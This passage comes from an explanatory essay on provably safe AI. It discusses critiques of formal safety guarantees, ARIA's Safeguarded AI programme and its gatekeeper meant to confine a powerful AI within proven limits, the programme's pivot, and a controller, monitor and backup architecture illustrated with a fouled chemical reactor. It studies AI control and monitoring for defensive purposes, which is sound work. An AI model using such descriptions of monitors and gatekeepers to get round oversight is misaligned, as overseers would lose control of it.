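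A commenter under Ammann's reply, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The commenter rejects the idea that cautious models can be both sound and informative, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The reactor is a small counterexample to both points. Its model gives a sound and useful range, and a monitor is still worth having because a heat exchanger can foul without the proof revealing it. But the reactor does not show that such a model is possible for human behaviour, which is the harder part of the objection.

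Dickson also predicted that AI wouldn't help much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Moon and Varshney's language models already wrote both specifications and proofs, though for a small program rather than for biology or human behaviour. Their empty safety property shows why people still have to check the result.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the actual machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. In a plant, engineers could use these to confirm that nobody has changed the controller's software, but they would still have to inspect the valves and heat exchangers.

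### ARIA changes course

ARIA backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to the programme's web page. In his original thesis, Dalrymple aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only within proven limits. One part of the programme was to train a controller for a complex physical system, at first in simulation. The controller needed a verified safety bound and had to beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience. The training would include a backup policy with weaker performance but stronger guarantees, for use whenever verification of the main policy failed.

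ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main £18 million award closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated project. The programme would instead build broader mathematical assurance tools for software and hardware as well as physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

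The programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, according to Ammann's 2026 thesis. It now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027. The cancelled work was the part most like provable MPC, so the change postpones the most direct test of whether the precedent applies to advanced AI.

Physical systems remain a later goal. For automated physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. A plant's predictive controller, model checks and safety trip play similar roles. Engineers normally assess these parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities, whereas ARIA's certificate would have to show that the monitor reacts early enough for the backup to succeed.

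The fouled reactor shows why the choice of backup matters. Suppose the monitor detects the model error when the temperature reaches 4.2 and switches to the backup. If the backup uses the same weakened cooling, the temperature keeps rising unless a favourable disturbance arrives. The separate emergency coolant, which is three times as strong as ordinary cooling, brings the temperature down to at most 2.24 in one step.
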